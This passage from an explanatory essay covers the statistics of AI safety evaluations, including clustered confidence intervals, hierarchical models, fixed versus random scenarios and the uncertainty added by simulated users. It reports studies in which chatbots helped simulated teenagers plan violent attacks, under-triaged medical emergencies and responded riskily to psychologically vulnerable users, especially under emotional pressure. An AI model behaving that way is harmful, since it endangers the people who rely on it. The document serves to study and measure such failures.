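None of these remedies fully deals with the lopsided shape of the data. Reversing signs assumes that deviations above and below the true rate are equally likely, yet scenario 10 lies 35 points above model A's average and no scenario can lie 35 points below it. The t interval is symmetric around 15% only for convenience. The Wilson interval with an effective sample size has a more sensible shape, but it treats the design effect as known. To allow for this, survey researchers commonly multiply the effective sample size by (1.96/2.262)², which here reduces it from 40 to 30 and widens the interval to 6% to 32%. The adjusted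 interval is probably the best simple choice for a test like model A's.

### Giving each scenario its own rate

A beta-binomial model accounts for clustering by assuming that each scenario has its own true rate, drawn from a beta distribution, and that the number of flags in that scenario follows a binomial distribution with that rate. If the beta distribution's two parameters add up to d, the intraclass correlation is 1/(1 + d). A large d means that the scenarios have similar rates. Model A's correlation of 0.20 corresponds to d = 4.

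The model also estimates each scenario's rate, pulling extreme results towards the average. With θ = 15% and d = 4, it estimates 2.5% for scenario 1 instead of zero, and 44% for scenario 10 instead of 50%. For a test with no flags in 200 conversations and a correlation of 0.2, the model's upper limit is 3.9%, compared with 6.9% from the effective sample size. The effective sample size was too cautious here because 200 clustered conversations offer more chances to catch a rare flag than 42 independent ones.

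Bowyer and colleagues tested a Bayesian version in simulations. They drew an overall rate θ from a flat prior and d from a prior with mean 1, then generated a rate for each cluster and yes-or-no results from those rates. To compute an interval, their method draws many pairs of θ and d from the priors, weights each pair by the probability it gives to the observed counts, and takes the middle 95% of the weighted values of θ. In small data sets, neither the ordinary normal-curve interval nor Miller's clustered version had the right coverage. Only the Bayesian clustered model had the right coverage across sample sizes.

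Bowyer and colleagues simulated the data from the priors that the Bayesian method assumes, as in their simpler simulations, which favours that method. They knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method for such clustered data, and they did not include t multipliers or the wild cluster bootstrap in their comparison. The result is good evidence against the plain clustered formula in small tests, but weaker evidence that the Bayesian model is the only alternative.

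Their model gives model A an interval of roughly 9% to 38%, noticeably higher than the others. Much of the difference comes from the prior on d. A d of 1 means an intraclass correlation of 0.5, so the prior implies more variation between scenarios than model A shows, and ten scenarios are too few to outweigh it. A prior favouring d = 4 would give a narrower interval from the same flags.

### Models with more levels

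Real tests often have more than one layer, such as repeats within personas within scenarios. *HiBayES* (2025), by Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, describes a framework for such nested data. It fits hierarchical Bayesian models, in which each layer has its own distribution. A common form, the generalised linear model, models the log-odds of a flag and adds a random amount (a random intercept) for each scenario. Other terms can capture the effect of a setting, such as how long the tested model reasons before it answers.

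*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, compares hierarchical models with simpler methods on question-and-answer benchmarks and on an agentic one, where AI models carry out tasks over many steps. Methods that ignored the hierarchy gave biased estimates and could suggest false differences between AI models. The cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole clusters, accounted for the hierarchy, but its estimates shifted considerably as the data changed. On the agentic benchmark, the hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to such changes. This stability is useful, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because a strong prior can make even a wrong estimate stable.

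A single beta distribution may be too simple if scenarios fall into distinct groups, with some harmless and others moderately risky. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) use a mixture of up to four beta distributions, choosing the number with a statistical criterion. They fit the mixture by maximum likelihood, which needs no prior on the parameters. They mainly aim to predict results over many attempts from a few trials per task.

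The same calculation is useful in safety testing. Suppose a user starts five conversations about one situation. If the conversations were independent and each had a 15% chance of being flagged, the judge would flag at least one with probability 56%. With the beta distribution for model A, the probability is 43%, because the flags concentrate in a few scenarios.

Tironi and colleagues calculated intervals for 20 models and three measures on 30 competition mathematics problems, with five trials per problem. Every interval contained the reference value, but the reference values came from 80 trials on each of the same 30 problems, so this result does not show how well the intervals would cover the rate on new problems. The intervals were 25 to 30 percentage points wide because they allow for the limited set of problems. A mixture of two beta distributions has five parameters, which is a lot to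 estimate from ten scenarios. In their largest data set, with 3,600 questions, the criterion selected a single beta distribution every time with five trials per question.

### What the models assume

All these models assume that the scenarios are drawn from a single distribution whose shape the analyst chooses, and that repeats within a scenario are independent once the scenario's rate is known. Tironi and colleagues list the second assumption as a limitation of their method. Ten scenarios provide little evidence about the distribution's shape, especially about rare scenarios with very high rates, so the upper end of the interval depends partly on the model, even when the priors look neutral.

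Informative priors can change the conclusion of a comparison. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) compares two invented models on three tasks with 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. Model B (unrelated to the model B in our data set) answers 115 of the 200 questions correctly and model A answers 100, and they tie on the other two tasks. A bootstrap interval for the difference in average accuracy includes zero, but the interval from a hierarchical Bayesian model with strong priors excludes zero and correctly identifies B as better.

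However, the correct conclusion came almost entirely from the priors, which count as much as about 4,000 extra answers per task and already put B's accuracy at 52.5% and A's at 50%. With the actual data, the analysis put B ahead by 1.3 percentage points. If the two models had tied on all three tasks, it would still have put B ahead by about 1.2 points.

A hierarchical model with broad priors is reasonable for a published safety rate if the report states the priors and shows how the interval changes under different ones. When the t interval and the hierarchical model's interval differ substantially, the test has too few scenarios to resolve the difference.

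### Claude's refusals in the violence test

In 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN tested ten chatbots by posing as 13-year-old boys planning violent attacks. According to AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, the chatbots gave 720 responses in total, and Anthropic's Claude refused 68% of the time. If the responses were split evenly, each chatbot gave 72, and Claude's rate corresponds to 49 refusals (68.1%).

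The number of scenarios greatly affects the confidence interval, but press accounts differ on it. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports 18, while Desmarais (2026), writing for Euronews, reports nine. Both could be right if each of nine scenarios had two versions.

| Number of independent observations | 95% Wilson interval for Claude's refusal rate |
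|---|---|
| 72 (every response) | 57% to 78% |
| 18 (one per scenario) | 45% to 85% |
| 9 (one per scenario) | 37% to 89% |

The lower two rows show extreme cases, in which either all responses to a scenario would be flagged or none would. With model A's correlation of 0.2 and four responses in each of 18 scenarios, the design effect is 1.6 and the interval is 53% to 80%. The correct interval depends on the actual correlation, which CCDH could calculate from its results for each scenario.

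ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused in more than half of cases. We can be confident that Claude's true refusal rate is above 50% if the responses were independent or moderately correlated, but not if they were strongly correlated. We can be much more confident that Claude refuses more often than Perplexity, which assisted in 100% of responses. Even if Perplexity's results amount to nine observations, the upper limit on its refusal rate is 28%, below the lowest figure in the table for Claude. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* described the findings as limited in scope and statistical rigour but still striking, which seems fair.

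### Sixteen versions of each medical case

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) is an extreme example of clustering. The study tested whether ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health tool for consumers, tells patients to seek care urgently enough. The researchers wrote 30 clinical scenarios, each with and without data such as laboratory values, and ran each of the 60 resulting cases in 16 variants. The variants changed the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. This produced 960 responses from 30 scenarios.

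NDTV reported that the tool underestimated the urgency of more than half of the simulated emergencies. It did so in 33 of 64 responses (52%), and if those responses were independent, the Wilson interval would be 40% to 63%. But they came from two scenarios. The tool underestimated a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses (88%) and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, in 5 of 32 (16%). The standard error based on these two rates is 36 points, so the 64 responses carry about as much information as two independent ones. With two scenarios, the t multiplier is 12.7, and the interval covers every rate from 0% to 100%.

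After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested four textbook cases, including stroke and bacterial meningitis. The tool recommended emergency care in all 128 responses. Adding these cases to the original two lowers the rate of underestimated emergencies from 52% to 17%. Ramaswamy and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that the tool is worse at recognising emergencies that are still developing. That is plausible, but it rests on two developing emergencies, one of which produced most of the errors. The extra tests also ran more than two weeks later, possibly on a different version of the tool.

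The published peer reviews show that the researchers knew the 16 responses to a case were clustered and non-independent. Their main hypothesis tests use a random intercept for each case, which changed one result. The tool's stated confidence averaged 79% when its advice was correct and 76% when it was wrong. When the responses were treated as independent, this difference had a p-value below 0.001. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if confidence and accuracy were unrelated.) With a random intercept, the p-value rose to 0.47. The tool had been more confident on easier cases, and within a case its confidence did not reliably indicate whether the advice was right.

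Another finding remained after the correction. In borderline cases, where two adjacent levels of urgency were acceptable, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses when friends or family played down the symptoms and in 3.3% when they did not. The 95% interval for the odds ratio is 3.7 to 36.6, well above 1, which would mean no effect. The 16 variants suit this question because each case appears both with and without the statement playing down the symptoms, so differences between cases largely cancel out.

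The variants add much less information about the overall rate of underestimated emergencies, which the supplementary tables give without an interval. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that the small emergency sample limits the rate's precision. One reviewer objected that if the variants hardly affect the output, "the model isn't truly being stress tested 960 times".

Their follow-up on suicidal thoughts supports that objection. In 14 cases with 16 variants each, they recorded whether the tool displayed a banner linking to a crisis line. The banner appeared in none of the variants for ten cases, in all 16 for two, and in 7 and 2 variants for the remaining two. The intraclass correlation is about 0.83, so the 224 responses carry about as much information as 17 independent ones.

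## Do the results extend to untested scenarios and personas?

Testers may care only about the ten scenarios used to test Model A, perhaps because each reproduces a known incident. Or they may want to learn about every situation in which a user could press for bad advice, and had time to write only ten. The flagged-response rate is 15% in both cases, but the confidence intervals should differ. The same choice arises for the four personas, which the calculations so far have ignored.

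### Fixed and random scenarios

Scenarios or personas are fixed if a repetition of the test would use the same ones again, and random if it would draw new ones. If both are fixed, only the conversations change from one test to the next. Model A was tested on 40 combinations of scenario and persona, called cells, with five conversations in each. The variance within a cell averages 0.105, so the standard error of the overall rate is √(0.105/200), or 2.3 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from 10.5% to 19.5%.

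If the scenarios are a random draw from a larger population, the clustered interval of 2% to 28% applies, with a standard error of 5.6 points.

Each interval is correct for its own target. The narrow one has 95% coverage for the rate that endless repeats of these 40 cells would give, but less than 60% coverage for the rate across all similar scenarios.

A test can also combine fixed and random parts. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) analyses a writing exam in which every form has the same two task types but different essay prompts. The task types are fixed, and the raters are random because they may change from one form to the next. To classify each part of a test, it helps to ask whether that part would stay the same if another team repeated the test.

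In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made this distinction for AI benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues), which sets out a statistical model for such tests. NIST's summary, *New Report*, defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on the questions in the benchmark and "generalized accuracy" as performance across the wider set of similar questions. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it includes the uncertainty from selecting the questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

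Evaluators often divide the standard deviation of the question scores by √n, where n is the number of questions. NIST finds that this gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. The formula counts differences between questions as error, although repeating the test with the same questions would reproduce them. For model A's ten scenario rates, it gives 5.6 points, more than twice the correct figure for a fixed set of scenarios.

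NIST also fitted generalized linear models with a random intercept for each question to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. This method requires more assumptions but gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. It also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on questions about whether arguments are logically valid. Their answers to each table question were more consistent, but their accuracy varied more from one table question to another. The table score is therefore easier to reproduce with the same questions but more likely to change with new ones.

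### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

In 1973 Herbert Clark (not the Clark who tested therapy chatbots) raised the same problem about words. He criticised psychologists for treating the participants in language experiments as a random sample but the words as fixed. Suppose thirty people recognise twenty nouns faster than twenty verbs. An analysis that allows only for differences between people can show that other people would respond similarly to these forty words, but not that people recognise nouns faster than verbs in general, because the twenty nouns may happen to be easy ones. Clark called generalising to other words from such an analysis the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy".

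Clark's remedy was to test the effect against both sources of variation. One analysis averages over words and gives a statistic F₁, and the other averages over people and gives F₂. (An F statistic divides the variation an effect produces by a measure of chance variation, so larger values are stronger evidence.) A conservative combination is

min F′ = F₁ × F₂ / (F₁ + F₂)

With F₁ = 8 and F₂ = 6, min F′ is 3.4. In an experiment of this size, each separate analysis would be statistically significant, but the combined one would not. Researchers make the same mistake if they test a chatbot with many repeats of a few scenarios, report only the variation between repeats, and then draw conclusions about chatbot safety in general.

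Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for educational and psychological tests, extends the idea to any number of sources of variation. The analyst names the object of measurement, such as a student or a chatbot, and the facets, which are the conditions that could have been different, such as the question or the rater. The analyst then estimates how much variance each facet and each combination of facets contributes, and calculates how precise the average would be for a chosen number of questions and raters.

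*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) applies the theory to benchmarks scored by language models, with the AI system as the object of measurement. Most earlier applications to language models took the test item as the object, which the paper argues assesses annotation quality rather than the benchmark's validity. The paper also notes that only adding judges, not test items, reduces error from judges who favour particular systems. The same logic applies to personas, and model A's results show how large the effect can be.

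### When every persona meets every scenario

Model A's test has a crossed design, meaning every persona appears in every scenario. (In a nested design, each scenario would have its own personas.) The table shows the number of flags in each cell, with five conversations per cell.

| Scenario | 1 to 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona 1 | 0 each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 of 50 | 6% |
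| Persona 2 | 0 each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 of 50 | 10% |
| Persona 3 | 0 each | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 of 50 | 16% |
| Persona 4 | 0 each | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 14 of 50 | 28% |

Persona 4 draws nearly five times as many flags as persona 1. Two conversations with persona 4 therefore resemble each other even if they come from different scenarios, but standard errors clustered by scenario treat them as independent.

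Two-way clustering counts both kinds of resemblance. The scenario part of the variance includes every pair of conversations with the same scenario, and the persona part includes every pair with the same persona. Pairs that share both appear in both parts, so the formula subtracts them once:

variance = scenario part + persona part − cell part

For each part, we add up the squared cluster deviations as before and multiply the sum by g/(g − 1), where g is the number of clusters.

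- For scenarios, the sum of squares is 114, and multiplying by 10/9 gives 126.7.
- For personas, the expected number of flags is 7.5 each, so the deviations are −4.5, −2.5, 0.5 and 6.5. Their squares add up to 69, and multiplying by 4/3 gives 92.
- For the 40 cells, the expected number is 0.75 each. The squared deviations add up to 43.5, and multiplying by 40/39 gives 44.6.

The total is 126.7 + 92 − 44.6 = 174.1. Dividing its square root by 200 gives a standard error of 6.6 points, compared with 5.6 for scenarios alone.

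The larger change is in the multiplier. A common rule takes the degrees of freedom from the grouping with the fewest clusters, which here leaves 4 − 1 = 3. The t multiplier is then 3.18 and the margin is about ±21 points. With the lower limit cut off at zero, the four possible targets give these intervals:

| Scenarios | Personas | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | 2.3 points | 10.5% to 19.5% |
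| Random | Fixed | 5.6 points | 2% to 28% |
| Fixed | Random | 4.8 points | 0% to 30% |
| Random | Random | 6.6 points | 0% to 36% |

An interval from 0% to 36% is compatible with a chatbot that almost never misbehaves and with one that does so in a third of conversations. Four personas are too few to support a claim about users in general. Using 3 degrees of freedom is cautious, because much of the error comes from the ten scenarios. The Satterthwaite approximation, which weights the degrees of freedom by how much each source contributes, gives about 9 and a margin of roughly ±16 points, but the interval still extends from 0% to 31%.

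Generalizability theory explains why having only four personas adds so much uncertainty to the overall rate. In model A's data, differences between scenarios account for about 20% of the variance of a single conversation, differences between personas for about 5%, and the remaining variation for about 74%. The overall rate averages over ten scenarios, four personas and 200 conversations, so we divide these shares by 10, 4 and 200. Scenarios then account for 54% of the rate's variance, personas for 36% and the remainder for 10%. The standard error from this method is about 7 points. The two-way formula gives a slightly smaller standard error, as it tends to when there are few clusters.

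If the testers added an unlimited number of scenarios but kept the same four personas, the standard error would still be about 4.3 points.

### SIM-VAIL's 30 user profiles

SIM-VAIL, a mental-health test of nine chatbots, shows how a significance test can leave unclear which scenarios and personas its result is meant to cover. In a February 2026 preprint, *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues combined five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression and mania, with six conversational aims, such as seeking approval for a risky action. Each of the 30 profiles talked to each chatbot three times, for 810 conversations in total. A judge model scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour.

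The preprint reports that the chatbots differed significantly, with F(8,540) = 5.37. The 540 is the degrees of freedom for the test's estimate of chance variation. It comes from 270 combinations of chatbot and profile, each repeated three times, which leaves 2 degrees of freedom per combination. The test therefore compared the differences between chatbots with the variation between repeats of the same chatbot with the same profile.

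This test can show that the chatbots differ on these 30 profiles. It gives little evidence about other profiles, because the differences between chatbots vary from profile to profile. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the two Grok models' overall pattern of risk was close to that of all the other models for users with obsessive-compulsive disorder, but extreme for users with mania. A test that included only obsessive-compulsive profiles would have missed the extreme result for mania, however many repeats it used.

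A test of whether the chatbots differ on new profiles needs a denominator that includes the interaction between chatbot and profile, which is how much the gaps between chatbots vary from profile to profile. With nine chatbots and 30 profiles, the interaction has 8 × 29 = 232 degrees of freedom. If the gaps vary greatly, the denominator is large and the evidence for a general difference is weak.

The final version, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, August 2026), reports a chatbot effect of F(8,540) = 102.40. The denominator is still the variation between the three repeats. The preprint's much smaller value probably came from how its software coded the categories. Under a common default, the "main effect" compares the chatbots on a single reference profile instead of averaging over all 30.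 An F of about 5 is roughly what one profile would give.

The published interactions are enough to redo the test for new profiles. The interaction between vulnerability and chatbot has F = 4.65, and the one between aim and chatbot has F = 2.31. The preprint gives F = 1.6 for the three-way interaction, which does not depend on the coding. Weighted by their degrees of freedom (32, 40 and 160), these average 2.1, so the correct denominator is 2.1 times the variation between repeats. This reduces the F value for the chatbot effect from 102 to about 48, still well above the threshold of about 2 for significance at the 5% level.

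The chatbot effect also holds under a stricter test. Profiles that share a vulnerability resemble one another, as do profiles that share an aim, so a claim about new vulnerabilities and new aims needs a two-way denominator. This denominator has the same form as the two-way variance and equals 4.65 + 2.31 − 1.6, or about 5.4. The chatbot effect is then about 19, still far above what chance would produce. Weilnhammer and colleagues used a test that was too narrow for a general claim. This did not affect the conclusion because the differences between chatbots were large, but it could have if they had been smaller.

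The published charts use a more suitable basis than the F tests. They show each chatbot's average with an interval calculated from its 30 profile averages, so the interval's width reflects differences between profiles.

None of the three reviewers in the journal's *Peer Review File* asked about the denominator. One said the statistics were outside their expertise, and another called them robust but questioned whether a score from 1 to 10 suited a linear model. The file does show a different error in the revised manuscript, which gave the chatbot effect as F(8,810) = 153.61, exactly 1.5 times the final value. The revision used 810, the total number of conversations, where the published version uses 540, so the revision apparently did not subtract the 270 averages estimated from those conversations. This would make the error variance a third too small.

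One reviewer questioned whether the results generalise, because people with the same condition express it differently depending on gender, ethnicity, education and other factors, while SIM-VAIL describes each condition by its core features. Weilnhammer and colleagues agreed, and replied that any finite simulated test may miss "islands of concern" where psychiatric risk meets unusual language or an under-represented group. An F test on the 30 profiles cannot detect such islands, because the interaction reflects only the kinds of variation that the profiles contain.

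### How much results depend on the scenario

Even a small interaction between model and scenario matters if a test has few scenarios. Suppose the judge flags each of two models in about 20% of conversations, and the interaction makes up 10% of the variance for each. The interaction alone would give the difference between their rates a standard error of about 6 points with ten random scenarios and about 1.3 points with 200.

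*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 voice assistants on 213 customer-service and workplace scenarios, with five trials each, and broke down the variance of the scores for some of the assistants. On the measures scored by a judge model, variation between trials of the same scenario made up 40% to 80% of the total and consistently exceeded the variation between scenarios. These shares are for single conversations, and scenarios can still contribute more to the uncertainty of an overall rate. Model A has a similar split, yet its ten scenarios contribute more than five times as much to that uncertainty as the variation within them.

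The variation between scenarios also depends on how similar the testers made them. *CyclicJudge* (2026) compares MT-Bench, whose questions differ widely in difficulty, with MindEval, a set of ten-turn therapy sessions with simulated patients. Scenario variance was roughly 10 to 100 times lower on MindEval, where every session has the same scoring criteria and only the patient profile changes. A MindEval average would therefore change little with new patients of the same type, but this doesn't show that it would be as stable for other kinds of conversation.

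### Hand-picked scenarios

Calculations that treat scenarios as random assume that the scenarios were drawn at random from a population. In practice, testers write the scenarios themselves, often choosing situations where they expect trouble. Critics can fairly object that the population is imaginary and that the wide interval describes sampling that never took place. Researchers make the assumption anyway. For example, *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three styles of prompt as a sample from a broader set of common prompting strategies.

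One option is to keep the wide interval but treat it as a lower bound on the uncertainty, because random sampling would produce at least this much error and the testers' choices add an unknown bias. This rule of thumb is useful but doesn't always hold. If testers deliberately cover very different situations, results may vary more between scenarios than they would in a random sample, and the interval then overstates the sampling error. The bias remains in either case. If testers chose scenarios that earlier models had failed, as OpenAI did for its mental-health conversations, the whole interval may lie above the rate in ordinary use.

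A better solution is to define a sampling frame before the test. This is a list of everything that could be included, such as all the situations in a developer's incident reports or all the topics in a sample of real conversations. The testers then draw scenarios from the list at random, and readers can inspect the list to see which wider population the results describe.

A frame can also narrow the interval. If the testers use k of the K scenarios on the list, the variance from differences between scenarios is multiplied by 1 − k/K. Suppose model A's ten scenarios were a random half of a list of 20, with the personas fixed. The standard error would be 4.3 points, between 2.3 for a fixed set of scenarios and 5.6 for an unlimited population. But a frame covers only what is on the list, so a frame built from past incidents would leave out new kinds of failure.

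Testers can also reweight the results to match real usage. The 15% for model A gives each persona a quarter of the weight. Suppose that 70% of actual users resemble persona 1, 15% persona 2, 10% persona 3 and only 5% persona 4. The weighted rate is

0.70 × 6% + 0.15 × 10% + 0.10 × 16% + 0.05 × 28% = 8.7%

The rate falls by more than six points without any new conversations, a larger change than the narrow interval allows for. The standard error for the fixed set rises slightly, from 2.3 to 2.6 points, because 50 conversations now carry most of the weight. Outside researchers rarely have the usage data needed to calculate such weights. Weights also cannot correct for users whom no persona resembles, or for simulated users who behave unlike the people they represent.

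The most modest claim covers only the tested scenarios and personas. This is enough to show that a chatbot can give a harmful answer. A developer checking whether an update resolved ten known problems also needs only the fixed-set interval.

Weilnhammer and colleagues partly take this position. They designed their profiles to stress-test chatbots, not to reproduce the full variety of real patients, and interpret the results as a "risk floor" rather than a complete account of risk. That interpretation is reasonable for the kinds of harm they found, since untested profiles may reveal others, but less reasonable for how often harm occurs. SIM-VAIL does not establish a minimum rate for real conversations, although the researchers write that even a modest "per-conversation risk floor" matters when millions of people use chatbots. Its simulated users had instructions to provoke unsafe answers,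 and every profile in the main test had a psychological vulnerability. When the researchers ran psychologically healthy control users with the same six aims, the scores for concerning behaviour were significantly lower.

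## What uncertainty do simulated users add?

In model A's test, one language model (the user model) played all four personas. A different user model would have written different messages from the same instructions, and real people's messages would have differed from both.

Simulated users make a flagged-response rate uncertain in three ways. First, a user model words its messages differently each time it plays the same persona. Repeats average out this variation, and the earlier intervals already include it in the variation within a cell. Second, another user model may be more persistent or more polite and so produce a different rate, which more repeats with the original user model cannot reveal. Third, real people may behave unlike any simulated user. This would bias the rate, and no interval calculated from simulated conversations alone accounts for that bias.

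### How small differences grow

Small differences between user models can grow over a conversation, just as they do between repeats. Suppose one user model presses on after 80% of refusals and another after 90%. If the chatbot keeps refusing, the first will press on past the tenth refusal in 11% of conversations and the second in 35%, so the second will reach the hardest part of the test about three times as often.

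The subject of a conversation can drift in the same way. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real user and a simulated user who sent the same opening message, asking for help starting a YouTube channel. By the third message, the real user had chosen alternate history as the topic and the simulated user internet mysteries. The channel's name and logo depended on that choice.

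*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such differences in a safety test. Simulated teenagers talked to 18 chatbots about mental health and related problems. When a chatbot set a limit, the researchers copied the conversation up to that point and continued each copy with a teenager who reacted differently. Emotional pressure from the teenager raised the failure rate by 11.9 percentage points for help with substance misuse and by 11.8 points for diagnosing mental-health conditions. A user model that pushes back more often would therefore produce more failures from the same scenarios.

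Two chatbots with the same scenario and persona also receive different messages, because the simulated user responds to what each chatbot writes. Models A and B share only the instructions to the simulated user. This is partly appropriate, because if a chatbot invites more pressure, the resulting flags should count against it. But changing the user model can then affect two chatbots differently. For example, a user model's tendency to press hard after refusals affects only chatbots that refuse.

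*DelusionEval* (2026) avoids the problem by replaying real users' transcripts. The tested model receives the conversation up to a chosen user message and writes the next reply, so every model answers the same messages and testers don't need a model to simulate the user. The drawback is that the tested model cannot influence what the user writes next.

### One agent, four user models

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of model simulating the user affects results on τ-bench, a customer-service test. An AI agent handles requests such as exchanging an order, and succeeds if it makes exactly the right changes to a database and gives the customer the required information. GPT-4o was always the agent, and four models took turns as the customer, each completing three runs of 115 retail tasks.

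| User model | Agent's success rate | Standard deviation over 3 runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% | 1.9 | 1.1 |

The paper prints the standard deviation after the "±" sign. Dividing it by √3 gives the standard error in the last column.

The agent scored 8.9 points higher when Sonnet 4.5 simulated the customer than when Sonnet 3.7 did. The standard error of this gap is √(1.9² + 2.0²), or 2.8 points, so the gap is about 3.2 standard errors. Three runs for each user model give about 4 degrees of freedom, so the p-value is 0.03 and the 95% interval for the gap is about 1 to 17 points.

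However, this is the largest of the six possible gaps between four user models, and picking the largest makes chance differences look real. Multiplying the p-value by six, a simple correction, gives 0.20. That is rather harsh, because the original p-value relies on a noise estimate from only six runs. Comparing all four user models at once, with the noise estimated from all twelve runs, gives F = 7.0 and a p-value of about 0.01. The choice of user model therefore probably matters on these tasks, though the size of its effect is uncertain. Seshadri and colleagues also note that they cannot tell how much of Sonnet 4.5's result reflects greater ability and how much reflects having seen the tasks in training.

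The four success rates have a standard deviation of 4.1 points. Subtracting the run-to-run noise leaves about 3.8 points, which reflects real differences between user models. Hundreds of runs with a single user model could nearly eliminate the noise, but they would not reduce the 3.8 points of uncertainty that come from the choice of user model.

### User models in mental-health tests

Mock and colleagues tried seven models as the simulated user and chose one, GPT-5.6 Terra, for all 32,555 conversations. Clinicians who did not know which model they were rating called its messages "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments, compared with 4 of 12 for the runner-up. The Wilson intervals are 32% to 81% and 14% to 61%, so the ratings barely distinguish the two models. We also can't tell from these ratings how the failure rates would have changed if the runner-up had played the teenager.

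*Lost in Delusion* (2026), which tests how chatbots respond to deluded and distressed users, also uses one user model for its 30 personas. Two raters with clinical psychology training checked whether a sample of its messages showed the intended distress and delusions. This helps confirm that the user model followed its instructions, but another model could pass the same check and still get different answers from the chatbots.

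*MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 language models as therapists, first with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the simulated patient and then with GPT-5. The two rankings agreed on the order of 57 of the 66 pairs of models (86%), although the distribution of scores changed. Some of the nine reversals may be due to chance, because three pairs of neighbouring models were statistically tied in the original ranking. Rerunning the test with the same patient model would show how many reversals to expect from chance alone.

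MindEval is close to a safety test but excludes imminent self-harm and other high-risk situations. It also scores therapy quality from 1 to 6, so it doesn't estimate how much a flagged-response rate would change.

### Simulated and real people

Seshadri and colleagues also had people play the customer. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each attempted four of 18 tasks. The researchers had chosen three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, defined by how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with GPT-4o as the customer. Because of this selection, the agent's average success rate with the simulated customer was 50%, compared with 45.2% with American participants.

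Simulated and human results differed more at particular simulated success rates than these averages show. The average absolute difference, which the paper calls the calibration error, was 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulated customer, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs.

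Part of this error comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five times in a row 33% of the time, so some of the "always failed" tasks would go better in fresh simulated runs too. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks changed level, which they took as a sign of sensitivity to the prompt. But a task with a true success rate of 50% would change level about 75% of the time with no change to the prompt. It would be fairer to use one set of simulated runs to sort the tasks and another to compare with people.

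The sorting problem matters much less when groups of people are compared with each other. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained significant after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The agent's 50% success rate with the simulated customer is about right for the white speakers but more than ten points too high for the Black speakers.

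Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, found a larger gap in the averages. They compared 31 user models with 451 people on 165 airline and retail tasks, using the same agent throughout. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with user models. The 77.8% is the highest of 31 results, so it exaggerates the typical gap, but the agent did succeed more often with most of the general-purpose user models than with people.

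Zhou, Sun and colleagues say that simulated customers put the agent in "easy mode" by volunteering details early, staying polite and rarely complaining when it makes a mistake. About 29% of the people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained to imitate users or human-like behaviour than it did with people, which the researchers attribute to the models following instructions poorly, not to realism. Prompting one user model to reveal information gradually and show frustration made it less polite, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index.

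*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found similar habits beyond customer service, across 16 subjects including mental health. The study compared seven simulators with 1,000 real conversations from public chatbot logs. Simulated users tended to be easier to satisfy and revealed more about themselves. Those built by prompting general-purpose models wrote between 309 and 2,102 words per conversation, compared with 150 for real users. A model trained on real users' messages came closer to real users on most measures, though its training data came from one of the two logs that supplied the real conversations. Liu and colleagues warn that simulation may make chatbots look too good, but they did not test whether chatbots did worse with the real users.

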